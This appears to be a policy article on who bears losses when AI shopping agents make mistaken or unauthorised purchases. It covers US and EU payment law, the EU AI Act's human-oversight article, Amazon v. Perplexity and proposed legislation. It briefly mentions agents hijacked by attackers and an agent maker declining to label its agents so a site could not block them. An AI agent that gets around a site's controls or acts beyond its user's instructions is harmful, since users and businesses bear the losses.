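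The threshold is hard to set. A duty that covers only very large customers will miss most fraud, but one that covers everyone will force students and hobbyists to hand over identity documents to rent a single chip.

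## Who the law makes responsible for a missing check

The US, the EU and the UK haven't yet passed a law specifically for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling disputed payments. When an agent buys the wrong thing, banks and courts have to apply older rules, many of which assume that a person approved the payment or read the contract.

### The holiday example

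*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a purchase that these rules handle badly. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly leaves out checked bags.

The trip is wrong, but the user authorised every payment and each company delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The user therefore can't easily claim that somebody stole the money or that the goods never arrived.

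### US payment rules

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorised payments, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The debit limit depends on how quickly the consumer tells the bank.

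The limits don't help if the payment counts as authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, concludes that it usually will:

| Payment | Rule | If the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer | Regulation E | Presumed authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access |
| Consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | Arguably authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
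| Business's bank transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Binding if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The small shop therefore has less protection for bank transfers than its customers do. It also bears a risk as a seller, because a customer who dislikes what an agent chose has a reason to describe the problem as a failed delivery. If the customer wins a credit card dispute, the merchant usually pays. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's platform by contract, but small ones may lack the bargaining power.

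Regulation E isn't entirely clear about agents. Its exception for shared access refers to a "person" whom the consumer gave access to the account, and an agent may not be one. Even if it isn't, the consumer might still bear the loss, because a bank could argue that the agent is only a tool and the consumer made the payment. A hijacked agent raises a harder problem, since the consumer never gave the attacker access. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation, and hijacked agents seem the most likely reason.

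Some banks have tried to use their terms to settle who is responsible. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has deemed instructions from a customer's agent "to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, Faisal, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several other large US banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

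These terms may not be enforceable everywhere. Federal law bars banks from using a contract to take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E, so the terms matter most where it is unclear what the consumer authorised. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover agents' mistaken purchases, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*

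Banks can reasonably complain that they may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed. Panellists discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Signed mandates could supply the missing evidence, if the bank can get them.

### Customer authentication in Europe

European law goes further and requires a checkpoint. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must confirm that the customer is the one paying, using at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For most online payments, the confirmation must also apply to a specific amount and payee. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

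ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen suits this system well. An agent that buys shoes at three in the morning doesn't, because the customer can't confirm an amount and a shop that the agent hasn't chosen yet. Banks can skip the check for some payments, such as small ones or those to sellers on the customer's trusted list. A customer can also authenticate once and agree to later charges from a seller, as with a subscription. An instruction to buy one pair of shoes for up to €120 from any of three shops doesn't fit neatly into either arrangement.

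A bank can make payment easier by skipping the strong check, but it then takes on the risk that the payment is unauthorised. The customer generally owes nothing for an unauthorised payment unless they committed fraud. This rule wouldn't help the user in the holiday case, because the user did authorise the spending.

### Money-laundering checks

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, expects countries to make banks identify their customers and verify the identity and authority of any person who acts for a customer. An AI agent has no identity documents, so a bank must either treat the agent as the customer's tool or refuse it as a representative the bank can't identify.

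Treating the agent as a tool is more practical, but the bank then knows who owns the account without knowing who controls the agent. National laws require banks and many cryptocurrency companies to check identities, and a bank can't excuse a missing check by blaming an agent. Small shops don't have this duty, and the agent's maker usually doesn't either.

### Contracts that software makes

US contract law has accepted agreements between programs for more than 25 years. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed it. A federal law from 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The shop therefore probably has to pay for a domain its agent bought, even if nobody read the terms.

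The Uniform Act's rule for mistakes was designed for a person dealing with somebody else's software. A buyer who types 11 instead of 1 may be able to cancel if the seller's program gave no chance to correct the error, but the rule doesn't clearly cover a buyer whose own agent made the error. In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracts, which applies only in countries that enact it.

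EU consumer law still relies partly on the "buy" button. A website must label the button so that the consumer explicitly acknowledges a duty to pay. If it doesn't, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. An agent can press the button without the consumer seeing the label. EU consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days. That would help with the wrong shoes but not with the holiday, because the right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

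### Who should pay for the holiday

Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss. The first is the user, who chose to delegate and could have given clearer instructions. But nobody can list every condition in advance. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could fairly argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition.

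The agent's maker can test for such mistakes and have the agent ask before it books anything nonrefundable. It can also spread the cost of errors over many customers. But a maker that pays for every disappointing trip is also insuring users who change their minds, and it can't know preferences they never mentioned.

The airline knows its own baggage terms and gained from the change, so it should arguably pay if its agent hid that checked bags were not included. If the airline stated the terms clearly and the user's agent accepted them, it only bargained, and it had no way to know that the family needed to check luggage.

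A travel platform might have ranked the distant hotel first because the hotel paid for the position. Wagman argues that agent platforms need a duty of loyalty because fees or advertising from merchants create similar conflicts of interest that users can't see. The argument against holding the travel platform responsible is that an accurate listing didn't force the agent to choose that hotel.

The case against the payment provider is the weakest. The provider could refund the money most easily, but it probably saw only amounts and payees, and nothing about those was suspicious.

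To choose among the five, Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The answer can differ for each part of the trip. If the user gave the right dates, the maker should pay for the flights, because asking one question before a nonrefundable booking would have taken little effort. The user should pay for the hotel if they never mentioned the beach. Dividing the losses this way requires a reliable record of what the user asked for and what each agent agreed to.

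### The chip liability shift

The card industry has used liability to change behaviour before. In the US, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, but new cards and terminals cost money, and banks and shops each had reason to wait for the other to switch first.

In October 2015, the card networks changed their rules for most shops. If a card had a chip but the shop's terminal could read only the stripe, the shop's side bore the loss from counterfeit fraud. If the terminal could read chips but the bank had issued a card without one, the bank paid. Shops didn't have to buy new terminals, but keeping the old ones became riskier. Counterfeit fraud in shops fell, while criminals turned more to online payments.

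A similar rule could strengthen mandates. Google's protocol doesn't require digital wallets to catch reused mandates, but wallet providers would have a good reason to check for them if they had to pay for the extra purchases.

The comparison works less well for the holiday because it is easy to check whether a terminal can read chips, while deciding whether an agent chose a sensible hotel takes judgement. Even if all the companies supported mandates perfectly, the family would still be in a hotel far from the beach.

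Wagman also doubts that private standards will settle liability, because each company negotiating them would prefer that someone else pay. The chip shift succeeded partly because card networks could impose rules on both banks and shops. The networks are now extending those powers to agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires platforms for agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. A platform that complies can avoid Visa's penalties, but its customers can still sue it.

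### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Outside payments, the best-known duty to keep a person involved is in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

Most shopping agents fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. These are systems used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or intended for one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and justice. If the small shop used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would probably count as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that agents that aren't high-risk are still subject to transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an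 AI.

In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were realistic.

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed areas from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, until then, contracts will largely determine whether a person can really step in.

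The same paper points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, but that person need not always be present. The article requires human confirmation mainly for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. The evidence that approvers stop looking at what they approve supports this argument.

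### Where the AI Act fits agents poorly

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act covers agents in principle but fits them badly. The Act assumes that a system has a stable purpose and that regulators can assess its risks before it goes on sale. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives later. The job-screening agent, for example, might have started as an assistant for answering email.

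The Act partly anticipates this change of use. Under the 2026 amendment, a business that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that supplies a system. The original provider must help the business comply, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system this way. A small shop could therefore take on duties written for a software company without realising it.

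Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. The provider must build oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people, monitor the system and follow the instructions. But according to the paper, these duties don't clearly require it to set up every oversight measure the provider specifies. A strict regulator might interpret the duty to follow instructions more broadly.

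Article 14 also assumes that people can understand what a system is doing in time to halt or reverse it. An agent may act too fast for this, or do something a stop button can't undo, such as emailing a rejected applicant.

Suppose the job-screening agent fails because of another company's faulty tool. The toolmaker is generally neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so the main protection is whatever contract it has signed. Individuals can't sue under the Act itself, although other EU laws may give them a claim. National authorities and the EU's AI Office handle most enforcement, and the AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

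Gardhouse and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of how agents behave in use, and more attention to contract, tort and financial law. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic about Article 14. It argues that people can oversee agents effectively by planning in advance, provided they can inspect the system and interpret what it does. This would make compliance more practical, but the paper doesn't say who should be responsible for the planning, a gap that also worries Gardhouse and colleagues.

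### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US court case has tested whether a website can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity its agents weren't welcome, and Perplexity declined to label their visits, which would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a district court ordered a temporary ban on 9 March 2026.

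On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. The federal hacking law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon. It relied on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

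The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court expressly declined to create a new legal regime for agents. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its maker's computers and contacts a shop directly, as OpenAI's dots might. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and the decision does not require it to remove technical blocks.

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has returned to the district court. The decision is about access and doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken order, but a bank might cite it to argue that whatever an agent does with a customer's account is the customer's own act.

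### Official proposals and guidance

Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents addresses checkpoints most directly, through its four triggers for human approval. Under the framework, organisations should remain accountable for their agents, but following it is voluntary.

In the US, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the bill would require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and users would have to be able to withdraw the agents' authority. NIST would identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated a task. But the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment. If an agent bought a shirt after its user told it only to find one, the agent's maker, the shop and the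 payment company could each have an accurate record that doesn't show the purchase broke the instruction.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would place nearly twenty new duties on businesses that sell to consumers, and the EU's Parliament and Council haven't yet taken positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Chargeflow expects it to be the first law written for agents' purchases. But in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues leave open how well it would protect people who use agents.

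The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, an existing general rule, could cover a bank's own shopping agent. It requires financial firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm but lets firms decide how.

| Measure | Does it require a checkpoint? | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nobody yet |
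| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | No, they help decide where Article 14 applies | Published as a draft in May | Nobody |
| EU and UK payment authentication | Yes, for most online payments | In force | Banks and other payment firms |
| UK Consumer Duty | No set method | In force | Financial firms |
| US Regulations E and Z | No, they allocate losses | In force | Banks and card issuers |
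| Singapore's framework | Recommends approval at chosen points | Published | Nobody |
| US AI AGENT Act | No, mainly records and limits on delegation | Bill | Nobody |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | No general approval rule for agents | Proposal | Nobody |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | No, it limits one way of blocking agents | Appeal decided, case continues | Federal courts in nine western states |

### Required approval or liability

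A rule that requires human approval is easy to understand and applies before harm occurs. It also protects people who would never sue over a $30 shirt. But a firm can satisfy such a rule with a button that people press without reading what they are approving, and then cite that approval when something goes wrong.

Under a liability rule, a firm pays for certain losses and decides for itself how to prevent them. Suppose an agent is about to book a $1,500 nonrefundable flight, and approval would take a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour. Asking for approval is worthwhile if it prevents a total loss in more than one of every 3,000 bookings. A firm that had to pay for wrong flights would probably ask, though it wouldn't ask about a one-cent address check. It might also find that software catches wrong dates better than a tired traveller does.

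This works only if the loss falls on somebody who can prevent it. If the agent's maker uses its terms to put the whole loss on the user, the maker saves little by asking the extra question. The makers and banks that offer agents would then have less reason to improve them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that existing principles of authorisation and liability apply to agents. These principles mostly cover theft and non-delivery, but the holiday example shows that they leave errors of judgement unsettled.

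Liability is also a poor remedy for harm that money can't repair or that exceeds the firm's assets. A small company whose agent disables a hospital can't compensate every patient, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. Requiring approval makes more sense in these cases, particularly if the approver sees few requests and has the authority and time to refuse.

European payment law offers a useful compromise for ordinary purchases. It requires a check by default but lets banks skip it in defined cases, and a bank that skips it generally has to cover the loss if the payment was unauthorised. Lawmakers could extend this approach to agents' mistakes. An agent's maker could let it book nonrefundable travel without asking, but would have to refund the user if the booking contradicted a recorded instruction.
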